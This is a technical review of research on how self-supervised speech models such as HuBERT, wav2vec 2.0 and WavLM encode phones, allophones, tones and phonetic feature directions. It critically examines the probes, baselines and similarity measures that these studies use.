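*Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports results from probes trained on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 after as few as 100 steps of the networks' training. Scores for naming phonemes, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.18 to 0.76 in HuBERT and 0.83 in wav2vec 2.0. Scores for finding the boundaries between phones were already 0.65 to 0.68 after 100 steps and rose only to 0.76 and 0.79. A boundary is mostly an abrupt change in the sound, which a barely trained network already reflects fairly well.

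Some work uses the input audio as its baseline instead of an untrained network. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested whether the difference between [d] and [t] in a model's activations matches the difference between [b] and [p]. In HuBERT's last layer, such relations held for 94% of the sets of four phones they tried, compared with 19% in MFCCs and none in mel spectrograms, both of which are computed directly from the audio.

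*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) shows most clearly how much the choice of baseline matters. The study used RSA on vowels in fifteen languages to compare the distances between vowels in each network with their distances on a plot of F1 against F2. A perfect match scores 1.

| Representation | Median score |
|---|---|
| Networks trained on speech or other audio | 0.90 |
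| Spectral features with no learning | 0.85 |
| Networks with random weights | 0.50 |
| A network trained on images | 0.33 |

Training appears to have added 0.40 over the untrained networks, but only about 0.05 over ordinary spectral features. Random weights had scrambled much of the arrangement in the sound, and training mostly preserved or restored it. The test favours spectral features, because formants are acoustic measurements and a network could be excellent at recognising vowels without reproducing the formant plot. Even so, a study that reported only the untrained control would have made the effect of training look about eight times as large.

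Khaous and Wisniewski also found that coarser categories raise the scores of weak representations more than those of strong ones. When they merged 28 English vowel categories into 12, the scores of the six weakest representations rose by 0.12 on average, and those of the six strongest by only 0.03. One strong self-supervised model's lead over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.32 to 0.22. The division between vowels and stops is far coarser than either set of vowel categories, so an untrained copy of a network is likely to do well on the contrast that experimenters use most often.

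## Sounds that are alike but belong to different categories

The /p/ of "peak" ends with a puff of air, which phoneticians call aspiration, and the /p/ of "speak" does not. Phoneticians write the first as [pʰ] and the second as [p], and call them allophones of /p/, meaning different phones that belong to one phoneme. The two differ mostly in voice onset time, the delay between the release of the stop and the start of vocal fold vibration. This delay is long in "peak" but short in both "speak" and "beak", so the stop of "speak" sounds a lot like /b/, and a listener who heard it alone could take it for either /p/ or /b/.

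The "p" in "speak" is phonetically closer to the "b" in "beak", but English speakers group it with the "p" in "peak". Most experiments so far could not separate phonetic similarity from membership in the same category.

### Two probes on the same stops

Martin and colleagues used these stops in the main experiment of their 2023 HuBERT study, which also supplied some of the controls in the previous section. They used recordings of 26,793 words and 9,592 invented words, all spoken in isolation by one person. For each stop at or near the start of a word, they averaged HuBERT's activations over the stop's duration. They then trained two probes on these averages, using different labels for each.

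| Probe | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Phonetic | "peak" | "speak", "beak" |
| Phonemic | "peak", "speak" | "beak" |

They did the same for /t/, /st/ and /d/ and for /k/, /sk/ and /g/, and averaged the results. A phonemic probe could succeed just by detecting the preceding [s], traces of which are likely to remain in the activations. Martin and colleagues therefore added a third class to both tasks: other consonants between [s] and a vowel, such as the /k/ in "ski". A probe that relied on the [s] alone could not distinguish these from the stop after the [s] in "speak".

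The score was the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a probe ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Both probes' scores rose from near chance to high within the first few of HuBERT's seven convolution layers, dipped at the seventh, and became nearly perfect in the 12 Transformer layers that follow. The untrained copy's scores showed the same early rise and dip but stayed far lower after that.

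Differences can be hard to see when scores are nearly perfect, so Martin and colleagues compressed each layer to a few principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. They used other tasks to choose how many components to keep, requiring that the compressed activations distinguish consonants from vowels and stressed vowels from unstressed ones, but not reveal what kind of sound came four places earlier or later. This left 16 components each for HuBERT and its untrained copy. HuBERT now clearly outperformed both the untrained copy and a version trained on non-speech sounds. The phonemic probe did better than the phonetic one in HuBERT's late convolution layers and early Transformer layers, while the phonetic probe did relatively better in later layers. They suggested that phonetic detail is more useful for predicting the short masked stretches in HuBERT's training.

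The phonemic scores are hard to interpret because the untrained network and the non-speech network, which had no opportunity to learn the phonemes of English, also did better on the phonemic task than on the phonetic one. Martin and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suspected that their one speaker had different voice onset times in "speak" and "beak", which would make the second class of the phonetic task a mixture.

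A more general problem is that a probe could assign consonants to /p/, /b/ or a third class even if the activations recorded only three facts about each consonant: whether it is aspirated (a), whether an [s] precedes it (s) and whether it is a lip stop (l), each as 1 or 0. The probe could give /p/ a constant score of 0, /b/ a score of 1 − 2a − 2s and the third class a score of 1 − 2l, then choose the class with the highest score.

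| Consonant | a, s, l | /p/ | /b/ | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "peak" | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "speak" | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "beak" | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| "ski" | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The probe classifies all four correctly, although nothing in these activations corresponds to the phoneme /p/. The third class rules out a probe that relies only on [s], but not one that combines [s] with the lip closure. The probe is trained on labels that group "peak" with "speak", so its success cannot show that the network groups them. A similarity test could show this by measuring whether the stop in "speak" is closer to the one in "peak" or the one in "beak", but Martin and colleagues trained only probes. Their study shows that HuBERT keeps the information needed to group the stop in "speak" with either one, and that HuBERT's training made this information much easier to extract.

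### Different sounds, one ending

The English plural ending also changes its sound without changing its function. It is [z] in "dogs", [s] in "cats" and [ɪz] in "dishes", depending on the sound before it, and the verb ending in "runs" and "jumps" follows the same rule. Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, tested whether wav2vec 2.0 represents these forms alike. They subtracted the vector for "shirt" from the vector for "shirts", added the difference to the vector for "cheese", and checked how close the result came to "cheeses" among 334,008 recorded words.

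In the network's activations, the method worked much better than chance, but often less well when the two endings sounded different. For example, the difference between "exist" and "exists" predicted "lips" well, but was less accurate for "daughters", whose ending sounds different. The researchers then trained a linear projection of the activations to bring recordings of the same word together and push different words apart. In this projection, the form of the ending made little difference.

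Gauthier and colleagues concluded that the geometry follows regularities in where particular sounds occur, and does not directly represent phonemes or grammatical endings. The pattern looks like a category covering three different sounds, but the projection also extended it to "beside" and "besides", which are not singular and plural. Given "bay", it favoured "bays", which follows the rule for plurals, over "base", which breaks it. The tolerance for different sounds also appeared mainly after training with word labels, so it is weak evidence about what wav2vec 2.0 had learned from unlabelled speech.

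Keeping allophones apart helps speech models assess pronunciation. *Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) compared how well models do this task with how much they encode about a phone's surroundings. Performance improved with this information up to a point, then levelled off. A network that merged all varieties of /p/ would be worse at the task.

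### Boundaries and gradients

Experiments on people often use a continuum, a series of artificial sounds that changes in small equal steps from one phoneme to another. Alishahi and colleagues describe the classic case, in which the voice onset time increases from /ba/ to /pa/. Listeners identified every syllable below 25 milliseconds as /b/ and every one above it as /p/. They also failed to notice differences between syllables on the same side of the boundary. Syllables at 0 and 20 milliseconds would sound the same, while syllables at 20 and 30 would sound different, although the second pair is physically closer. Infants of one and four months changed how much they sucked only when the syllables moved from one side of the boundary to the other.

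According to the review in *Categorical Perception* (2020), categorical perception has two signs: identification changes abruptly near a category boundary, and people discriminate sounds better there than well inside a category.

The strong version of categorical perception, in which listeners discard everything except the category, has not held up well. In *Gradient effects of within-category phonetic variation on lexical access*, McMurray tracked people's eyes as they chose which of four pictures matched a spoken word. As the voice onset time approached the category boundary, they looked more often at the picture for the competing word, even when the sound was still on the correct word's side. In a later review, *The myth of categorical perception*, McMurray argues that people encode sound largely continuously and keep the fine detail because it makes processing more flexible.

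A network should therefore not fail a test for categories just because it preserves differences within them. But it should pass only if its activations do more than change as steadily as the sound does.

### A continuum from /l/ to /r/

De Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024), in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, looked for a boundary in wav2vec 2.0. They used synthetic speech to make an 11-step continuum from "lih" (step 0) to "rih" (step 10). For each intermediate sound X, they compared a layer's activations with those for the two clear endpoints, L and R:

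sim(X, R) = 1 − D(X, R) / [D(X, R) + D(X, L)],

where D is cosine distance. In a version of the network further trained to write letters, this similarity passed 0.5 at step 5, the same step at which the network began to favour the letter R over L in its output.

The crossing at 0.5 is little evidence of a category boundary, because the formula gives 0 at one end and 1 at the other, so the similarity has to pass 0.5 somewhere. An S-shaped curve can also appear without a boundary. If the activation vector turned by the same small angle at every step, cosine distance would grow roughly with the square of the angle, and the similarity would be about 0.06 at step 2, 0.31 at step 4, 0.69 at step 6 and 0.94 at step 8. The formula alone would make this steady change look like an abrupt change of category.

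*Sylber* (2024) introduces a network that represents speech in syllable-sized units. It tests whether a network's representations are categorical by using artificial transitions between rhyming words and an index that is close to 0 when they are. By this measure, the Sylber network's own representations were categorical. The test leaves out vowels because people perceive them categorically less consistently than they do consonants.

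The more informative part of the l–r experiment varied the preceding consonant. English words can begin with "tr" but not "tl", and with "sl" but not "sr". Listeners who hear a sound halfway between /l/ and /r/ tend to hear /r/ after [t] and /l/ after [s]. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema spliced [t] or [s] onto the same source syllables, so the ambiguous sound had no natural traces of the consonant before it. The network switched to R at step 4 after [t], but not until step 6 after [s].

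This shift began around the fourth Transformer layer and was generally largest for the most ambiguous sounds. It also occurred, more weakly, in the network trained only on unlabelled speech. An untrained network and one trained on non-speech sounds showed no consistent shift, though their measurements were noisy. Training on English speech therefore appears to cause the shift, even without transcripts.

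The shift may not require categories. A network that learns to predict missing stretches of English will do better if it favors r-like sounds after [t], and it could learn this from many overlapping acoustic patterns without forming a unit for /r/. The experiment used only two synthetic voices and one pair of sounds, and De Heer Kloots and Zuidema called for tests in more contexts.

### Mandarin tones

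*Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (Kirby, Krehan and Gubian, 2026) reports a different result from a larger experiment with the same similarity measure. The experiment used two tones of Mandarin, a language that distinguishes words by pitch. Tone 3 usually starts low and falls, while Tone 4 starts high and falls. After a syllable that ends high, Tone 3 starts higher and so sounds more like Tone 4. Human listeners compensate by classifying an ambiguous syllable as Tone 3 more often after a high ending and as Tone 4 more often after a low one. Their responses to isolated syllables fall in between.

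Kirby and colleagues made about 192,000 test sounds from the speech of 40 people. They compared a wav2vec 2.0 network trained on 1,000 hours of untranscribed Mandarin with a version further trained on 178 hours of transcribed speech. In the first network, the similarities showed no compensation for the preceding tone at any layer. In the second, some ambiguous syllables moved towards Tone 3 after Tone 1, which ends high. But the shift was small, and syllables after Tone 2, which also ends high, behaved more like those after Tone 4, which ends low.

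Probes gave more favourable results, showing some compensation in both networks. Their responses most resembled people's in the eighth layer of the transcript-trained network. However, they failed on isolated syllables, which people classify easily. On the transcript-trained network, they strongly favoured Tone 4 whatever the pitch. The probes were trained on syllables inside whole utterances, which may partly explain this failure. Kirby and colleagues note that a good probe score shows only that the categories are accessible, and that a probe can use other properties that happen to correlate with them.

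The l–r study concerns which consonants can follow each other, and the Mandarin study concerns how a neighbouring tone distorts pitch, so the two do not directly contradict each other. Kirby and colleagues also note that pitch depends on many other things, including the speaker's range and the intonation of the sentence, so the effect of one preceding tone may be hard to isolate. Still, the Mandarin result limits how far the l–r finding generalises, because sensitivity to context in one contrast does not mean that a network adjusts for context as listeners do.

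### Moving the boundary

Listeners can also change their boundaries between categories. In a Dutch experiment, one group heard a sound midway between [l] and [r] at the end of words such as "appel" (apple), where only /l/ makes a word. Another group heard the same sound in words such as "wekker" (alarm clock), where only /r/ does. Afterwards, the second group classified more of an l–r continuum as [r] than the first group did.

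Scharenborg, Tiesmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing Phoneme Category Adaptation in Deep Neural Networks*, repeated this experiment with a phone recogniser trained on about 64 hours of Dutch. They retrained three copies of it on the 200 words from the human experiment, of which 40 ended in [l] and 40 in [r]. The first copy received the natural words, the second received words with the ambiguous sound in place of every [l], and the third received words with it in place of every [r]. Unlike the listeners, the networks received the intended phone as a label.

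| Retrained with | Ambiguous sound labelled [l] | Ambiguous sound labelled [r] | Natural [l] correct | Natural [r] correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural words | 46.9% | 8.6% | 97.6% | 95.0% |
| Ambiguous sound as [l] | 81.5% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Ambiguous sound as [r] | 0% | 88.9% | 97.6% | 72.5% |

Both networks learned the new label from 40 words, although they went through the material 50 times. The network that learned to call the ambiguous sound [l] no longer recognised any natural [l], and labelled most of them as a vowel like "o". Scharenborg and colleagues attributed this to forgetting, since its retraining words contained no natural [l]. The network had replaced natural [l] with the ambiguous sound, whereas a listener would have widened the category to include both. The network that learned [r] behaved more like a listener and still recognised 29 of 40 natural [r]s.

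The researchers also checked whether the change reached the hidden layers or only the final decision. At each layer, they divided the ambiguous sound's average distance to [l] by its average distance to [r], so a larger ratio means the sound is relatively closer to [r].

| Retrained with | First hidden layer | Third hidden layer | Fifth hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural words | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 0.93 |
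| Ambiguous sound as [l] | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Ambiguous sound as [r] | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.28 | 2.28 |

Retraining clearly rearranged the [r] network's hidden layers. For the [l] network, Scharenborg and colleagues reported a small shift in the expected direction, because the ratio falls in the higher layers. But the ratio also falls in the network retrained on natural words, and at the output it falls further. Their plots of one hidden layer show the ambiguous sounds moving towards [l], but the distances give little support for this shift.

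The experiment also did not measure a boundary. The researchers tested the networks only on the sounds they had just learned, whereas the listeners classified a whole continuum. The networks may have learned which category a new sound belongs to without changing how they divide the sounds around it.

### Native discrimination without phonetic categories

Evidence from infants also seems to imply categories. At six to eight months, American and Japanese infants distinguish English /r/ from /l/ about equally well. By ten to twelve months, the Americans do better. A common explanation is that by then infants have learned the vowel and consonant categories of their language.

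Schatz, Feldman and colleagues (2021), in *Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories*, found a model that reproduces the difference without learning such categories. It is a Gaussian mixture model, a statistical method that treats the data as coming from a number of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. The researchers trained separate models on American English and Japanese, using between nine and 20 hours of speech for each and no transcripts or marked boundaries. The input was the usual 39 MFCC values every 10 milliseconds. After training, the model represents each frame x by the probability that it came from each cluster k:

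p(k | x) = π_k N_k(x) / Σ_j π_j N_j(x),

where π_k is the share of the data in cluster k and N_k(x) is how likely that cluster is to produce x. With two equally common clusters that produce a frame with likelihoods 0.3 and 0.1, the frame becomes (0.75, 0.25).

The researchers then ran ABX tests on these probabilities. Of 1,295 contrasts in the two languages, 81.7% were easier for the model trained on the language the contrast came from. The English models were much better than the Japanese ones at telling /r/ from /l/, and one hour of training speech was enough for this gap to appear reliably.

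Schatz and colleagues found that the English model's clusters did not match phonemes, although an ordinary similarity test would suggest that the model had learned /r/ and /l/. There were 10 to 20 times as many clusters as the language has phonemes, and each stayed dominant for about a quarter of the length of a phoneme. When one speaker repeated a word ten times, the middle of its central phone fell into about two clusters, and with ten speakers it fell into about three. A recogniser trained on phoneme labels passed the same tests, so the recordings do not explain the mismatch.

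The model shows that similarity can match the categories of a language even when no unit corresponds to them. If many small clusters cover the region around /r/ and /l/, a frame of /r/ and a frame of /l/ will usually activate different clusters, which is enough to pass an ABX test. Clusters of average activations can also match the categories without such a unit, and averaging hides any differences among the [r]s. To infer a category, one would also have to show that its members share a representation that lasts about as long as the sound and stays the same across speakers. Schatz and colleagues apply a stricter condition to infants, counting categories that are only implicit in a continuous representation as learned only if later processing both can extract them and is shown to do so.

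Their result removes one reason for assuming that infants have phonetic categories but, as they say, does not show that infants lack them. Feldman, Goldwater and colleagues (2021), in *Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?*, develop the alternative that infants learn a perceptual space, in which experience changes the distances between sounds without first dividing them into categories. *Simulating Early Phonetic and Word Learning Without Linguistic Categories* extends the idea to words with STELA, a model that learns by prediction from raw speech. STELA reproduced some patterns of early sound and word learning, and the analysis suggested that categories may emerge at the end of learning.

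Such models still do not fully explain how infants learn speech sounds. Poli, Schatz and colleagues note in *Modeling the initial state of early phonetic learning in infants* (2024) that the models do not reproduce the observed course of learning. Larger networks do not necessarily resemble infants more closely. According to *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025), earlier tests found no native-language advantage in HuBERT or wav2vec 2.0, although a simple clustering model shows one.

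The latest work partly restores the link with phonemes. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) trained a self-supervised model separately on the speech around each of eight children, in the order the child heard it. The abstract describes the model's units as corresponding to the English phoneme inventory. The fuller account is closer to Schatz and colleagues, and more cautiously describes the units as becoming increasingly aligned with phonetic structure but remaining fine-grained and dependent on context. The model also had an easier task than the children, because Raviv and colleagues replaced the home recordings with clean synthetic speech generated from transcripts, which removed the background noise and the speakers' own pronunciation.

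## Models trained on unlabelled speech

Räsänen and colleagues trained autoencoders without phone labels. These networks only had to copy a short stretch of sound, and they separated phones hardly better than the input did. Newer self-supervised models are trained to predict a hidden part of the recording from the rest. They can't do this by copying, and they predict better if they learn which sounds tend to follow which.

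In wav2vec 2.0 (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), seven convolution layers turn the raw waveform into one vector every 20 milliseconds. Training masks about half of these vectors, in stretches averaging 299 milliseconds, long enough to hide three or four phones. A Transformer processes the sequence and, at each masked step, must pick the true sound unit from 101 candidates, 100 of which come from other masked moments in the same recording. HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) has nearly the same architecture but predicts cluster labels, which come from MFCCs in the first round of training. For the next round, the developers cluster the activations of a middle layer of the first network and train a new network to predict those clusters. WavLM (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) keeps HuBERT's task but mixes noise or a second voice into some recordings, while the targets still describe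 the original speech. Its developers also trained it on 94,000 hours of more varied recordings, compared with 60,000 hours of audiobooks for the large HuBERT.

To make a recogniser, developers add an output layer for letters and train the network further on transcribed speech with CTC, leaving the convolution layers fixed. Ten minutes of transcribed speech, or 48 recordings, was enough for the large wav2vec 2.0 to get only 4.8% of words wrong on clean LibriSpeech recordings, though a separate language model, trained on text, helped choose the words. For the smaller wav2vec 2.0, replacing a simple language model with a better one cut the errors from 9.1% to 6.9%. Still, 48 recordings could hardly teach a network to sort speech sounds from scratch, so it had probably learned much of the sorting before it was trained on transcripts.

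### From clusters to directions

Clustering can show that [p] lies near [b] and far from the vowels, but not whether voicing, the only difference between [p] and [b] and between [t] and [d], changes the activations in the same way in both pairs.

The table gives the activations of four units for these stops in two invented layers. The first unit marks stops made at the lips, and the second marks stops made at the ridge behind the teeth. In layer A, the third unit marks voicing for both places. In layer B, the third unit marks voicing only at the lips, and the fourth only at the ridge.

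| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| [p] | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0, 0) |
| [b] | (3, 0, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 1, 0) |
| [t] | (0, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0, 0) |
| [d] | (0, 3, 1, 0) | (0, 3, 0, 1) |
| [d] − [t] + [p] | (3, 0, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 0, 1) |

In both layers, [p] is 1 away from [b], [t] is 1 away from [d], and every other distance is between 4.2 and 4.5, so clustering gives the same tree for both. But in layer A, subtracting [t] from [d] leaves only voicing, and adding this difference to [p] gives exactly [b]. Layer A therefore has a direction for voicing, which layer B lacks. This kind of geometry shows how the classes are related to each other, which the clusters leave out.

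In *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions in the large versions of all three models. The idea comes from work on written words, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". They took each phone's phonetic features from the PanPhon database and listed every set of four phones in which the first two differ in the same way as the last two, whether in one feature or several. They found 236 such sets in TIMIT and 468 in VoxAngeles, a collection of single words from 95 languages other than English. Together, the sets covered 19 features.

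For each set, the researchers drew recordings of the phones at random, averaged the activations over each phone's duration and calculated cosine similarities. An analogy succeeded if

cos([b], a different phone) < cos([b], [d] − [t] + [p]) < cos([b], another [b]),

where each term is an average over many draws and the gaps had to be larger than the sampling error. The result of the arithmetic therefore had to be more like [b] than other phones are, though it could be less like [b] than a second recording of [b]. The table gives the share of sets that succeeded, using the best layer of each network.

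| Representation | English | 95 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCCs | 19% | 19% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

All three models were trained only on English, and 68% of the sets from other languages include at least one phone that English lacks. WavLM nevertheless did as well on these sets as on the English ones. If its directions were only a by-product of learning English phones one by one, we would have little reason to expect them to fit sounds that were rare in its training data. HuBERT's score fell by half, but unfamiliar phones may not fully explain the drop. The VoxAngeles words come from a phonetics archive, and a model trained only on audiobooks may perform poorly on such recordings. Choi and colleagues say they cannot isolate why the models differ.

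### How much the criterion demands

Layer B would pass this test, although it has no common direction for voicing. There, [d] − [t] + [p] has a cosine similarity of 0.90 to [b], while the other three phones average 0.32, so the analogy succeeds as long as two recordings of [b] have a similarity above 0.90. It succeeds because [p] alone already has a similarity of 0.95 to [b]. The arithmetic lowers that similarity, but the criterion doesn't require the result to be closer to [b] than [p] is.

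Researchers who study word vectors have raised similar objections, and Choi and colleagues ran a second test to address them. It measures whether the step [b] − [p] is more like [d] − [t] than like a step between mismatched phones. The first two steps are identical in layer A and at right angles in layer B. The self-supervised models again did better than MFCCs and spectrograms on both sets of recordings, so common directions seem to exist. But this test could use only 36 sets for English and 112 for the other languages, and the pattern across layers was different. Scores were fairly even and usually peaked in the middle of the network, without the jump at the last layer that gave HuBERT and WavLM their best figures on the main test.

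The directions are also less general than the example in the title suggests. When Choi and colleagues computed a voicing direction from all the voiced and voiceless consonants, 256 random samples of each kind reproduced it almost exactly. A direction computed from a single pair of phones typically had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the general one, however many recordings were used. This was no better than a direction based on four random samples. They suggest that this is because the two phones in a pair often differ in more than one feature. The step from voiceless to voiced may also be only partly the same for stops and fricatives in these networks, which would put them somewhere between layers A and B.

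The comparison with the input also needs correcting. For the figures above, the software calculated MFCCs for the whole utterance and then took the part belonging to each phone. When it instead cut out each phone before calculating the MFCCs, their success rate rose from 19% to 67% on English and to 50% on the other languages. Choi and colleagues suspect that this is because the software then adjusted the loudness of each phone separately. Compared with these higher rates, wav2vec 2.0 no longer beats the MFCCs on either set, and HuBERT beats them only on English, but WavLM still beats them by a wide margin on both. The study had no untrained network as a control, so it is unknown how much of WavLM's lead comes from training and how much from the architecture, although the low scores of the convolution layers suggest that most of it arises in the Transformer.

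### Vowels early, consonants later

WavLM's success rate has three peaks: one in the first ten Transformer layers, one between layers 10 and 20, and the highest at layer 24, the last. Choi and colleagues separated the vowel-only sets from the consonant-only sets to see where the peaks came from. In both collections, vowels produced the first peak. Consonants contributed to both lower peaks in English, but mainly to the second in the other languages. Vowels and consonants both had their highest success rates at the last layer.

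Their explanation is that a vowel can be identified from a short piece of sound, while the evidence for a consonant is spread over its neighbours. In "apply", a listener can recognise the aspirated [p] from the way the formants of the first vowel move as the lips close, from the burst, from the noise after it and from the partly voiceless [l] that follows. A network needs several layers to combine these cues. As the explanation predicts, success rates fell when the researchers gave the models only the phone itself, without the surrounding sound. They also tested whether the peaks depended on particular features or on the number of features in which the phones differed, and found no clear effect of either.

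### Turning activations back into sound

If voicing is a direction, moving further along it should give more voicing. Choi and colleagues tested this by changing WavLM's activations and listening, so to speak, to the result. They first calculated a direction for each of eight features as

v = (average activations of phones with the feature) − (average of phones without it),

using vowels for vowel features and consonants for consonant features. They then picked a phone in a recording, added λv to the last-layer activations of its frames and left the other frames alone. At λ = 1 this adds the whole average difference, and the researchers chose λ at random between −5 and 5.

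WavLM can't produce sound, so Choi and colleagues trained two vocoders, networks that reconstruct speech from its activations. One learned from 585 hours of English and the other from about 1,300 hours of speech in 102 languages. They then altered 3,000 utterances from each collection and measured the acoustic property that phoneticians associate with each feature. Moving the activations along the direction for high vowels lowered F1, as raising the tongue does. Moving them towards back or rounded vowels lowered F2. Moving a consonant towards voicing shifted its energy to lower frequencies, and moving it towards hissing sounds such as [s] shifted the energy to higher ones. Choi and colleagues report that all eight measurements rose or fell steadily as expected in both collections.

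In individual cases, timing changed as well as frequency. Adding more voicing to a [b] made the vocal folds start vibrating sooner after the release, and adding a large amount made them vibrate while the lips were still closed. Adding nasality weakened the burst and introduced a low murmur. Rounding the vowel [i] lowered its formants together, although English has no rounded [i].

A vocoder is in effect a very large probe that outputs sound. The experiment shows that the directions carry acoustic information that another trained network can use, and it shows this in more detail than a probe that only outputs a feature label. It cannot show that WavLM, or a recogniser built on it, treats the altered activations as a more voiced sound, because neither processes them.

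The vocoder also makes the steady change hard to interpret. Choi and colleagues infer that the models encode features as a continuum and not just as present or absent. But a vocoder that has learned to turn one set of activations into [p] and another into [b] may well produce a sound in between when given their average, even if WavLM never produces such an average from real speech. At λ = 5, the activations are probably far from any the vocoder was trained on.

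Choi and colleagues ran two checks on the vocoder. With λ = 0, the reconstructed speech had nearly the same acoustic measurements as the original, so the vocoder did not distort them much. When they repeated the experiment with MFCCs and a vocoder trained on those, moving along the directions had little or no effect. This seems to rule out that any vocoder would give these results, but it is surprising, because MFCCs preserve the formants and adding the difference between high and low vowels ought to move F1. The lack of movement suggests that the outcome depends a good deal on how the vocoder handles unusual input. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one type of vocoder and that it may have caused some of the effects.

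### Recognisers built on these models

In an appendix to the same study, Choi and colleagues examine what happens to the directions when a self-supervised model is turned into a recogniser. They compare XLSR-53, a model trained with the wav2vec 2.0 method on 56,000 hours of speech in 53 languages, with two recognisers that other groups made by training it further to write phone symbols. Both recognisers had higher success rates than XLSR-53 in nearly all layers. Wav2Vec2Phoneme's rate rose sharply towards the output, while most of MultIPA's improvement came in earlier layers. Choi and colleagues suggest that the two differ because Wav2Vec2Phoneme learned from many more languages, which may push a network towards more general features, but this is a guess because they tested only one recogniser of each kind.

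The phone symbols do not encode the fact that [b] differs from [p] in the same way that [d] differs from [t], so the labels did not supply the relations that became stronger. But the labels do require the network to distinguish [b] from [p], and if it has already partly separated voiced from voiceless sounds, the easiest way to do this may be to increase that separation. The appendix includes no recognisers trained to output letters, which are more common than those trained to output phones.

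*Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* instead builds a recogniser from the directions. Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how far each frame of WavLM's last layer lies along each feature's direction, which gives a list of feature values for the frame. The recogniser then finds the phone in PanPhon whose features fit these values best. It can therefore name a phone absent from its labelled data, provided that each of the phone's features occurs there in other phones.

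This is a harder test of the geometry than the analogies, because the directions have to combine correctly for each sound. Given the true boundaries between phones, the error on VoxAngeles was 6.4 for phones that occur in TIMIT, which supplied the labels, and 9.4 for phones that do not. The error measure counts wrong features, so confusing a new phone with a similar one adds little to the error, which partly explains the small gap. Using only 18 of TIMIT's 4,620 training recordings to find the directions, less than a minute of speech, hardly changed the results.

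It is a weak recogniser. Without the true boundaries, its error on TIMIT was 22.9, against 7.2 for a version of WavLM fine-tuned in the usual way on the same labels. Supplying the boundaries cut its error to 11.1, so much of the difficulty lies in finding where one phone ends and the next begins. But the fine-tuned version reached 7.2 without being given the boundaries, so it must have learned something that the feature directions alone do not provide.

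### Neighbouring sounds in the same frame

A frame in the middle of the vowel of "catch" also contains traces of the consonants on either side. The activations must somehow distinguish the current phone from its neighbours. If a network added the same voicing vector whether the voiced sound was the current phone or the previous one, the activations would represent voicing the same way for a voiced sound after a voiceless one as for a voiceless sound after a voiced one.

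In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models use a separate set of directions for each position. They used the same three models and the same sets of phones, but took only the central frame of each phone instead of averaging over its duration. Single frames gave success rates about as high as the averages, and often higher.

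The researchers then sorted the same central frames by whether the previous phone was voiced, and used the groups to calculate a voicing direction for that phone. They did the same for the other features and for the next phone. In WavLM's last layer, the directions for different positions were close to perpendicular, so the voicing of one phone could change without altering the voicing value for its neighbour. Within each position, the features were related to each other in the same way. For example, the directions for high and low vowels were nearly opposite whether they described the current vowel or a neighbouring one.

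These layers have 1,024 dimensions, and two directions chosen at random in a space that large usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. The right angles show that the network doesn't reuse one voicing direction for every position, but they don't require any special arrangement. The repeated pattern within each position is better evidence of structure, because random directions would not reproduce it.

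The analogies worked less often for immediately neighbouring phones and almost never for phones two places away. Directions for the more distant phones existed, but they were shorter, so the rest of the activations could easily obscure them.

The researchers also tracked the activations from five frames before each boundary marked by TIMIT's phoneticians to five frames after it. Where a voiceless phone is followed by a voiced one, the frames before the boundary should indicate that the next phone is voiced, and the frames after it that the current phone is voiced. In WavLM these two signals crossed at the marked boundary, so the network seems to organise context by phones rather than by a fixed number of milliseconds. The curves are averages over many boundaries, and individual transitions may be much less tidy, as some in the researchers' example sentence are.

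Two frames of the same phone can therefore lie far apart merely because their neighbours differ, a variation that activation profiles average out.

### When the structure appears

Most studies examine a finished network, but De Heer Kloots and colleagues, whose non-speech control appeared above, followed six networks through training on 831 hours of Dutch: two of the wav2vec 2.0 type, two from HuBERT's first round and two from its second. Every 1,000 steps up to 100,000, they measured how well each layer separated 37 Dutch phones, using 50 examples of each from one audiobook reader. They used labelled examples to find the 36 dimensions that best separate the phones, then computed the silhouette score for new examples in that smaller space rather than on the raw activations. This keeps irrelevant units from hiding a distinction, but it makes the measure closer to a probe than to an ordinary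 similarity test.

De Heer Kloots and colleagues found that the wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT networks learned phones, syllables and words more or less together, after the early rise in acoustic similarity and before grammar. The layer at which each kind of structure was strongest settled between 10,000 and 50,000 training steps, and doubling the training to 200,000 steps improved the phone scores very little.

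The recognisers improved over the same period. The researchers took copies of the second-round HuBERT networks at different points in training and trained them further on transcribed Dutch. On held-out audiobooks, copies taken after 100 steps got more than half the words wrong, those taken after 10,000 steps got about a quarter wrong, and those taken after 100,000 steps got 8% wrong. Many other things in the networks changed at the same time, so this doesn't show that the phone structure caused the improvement.

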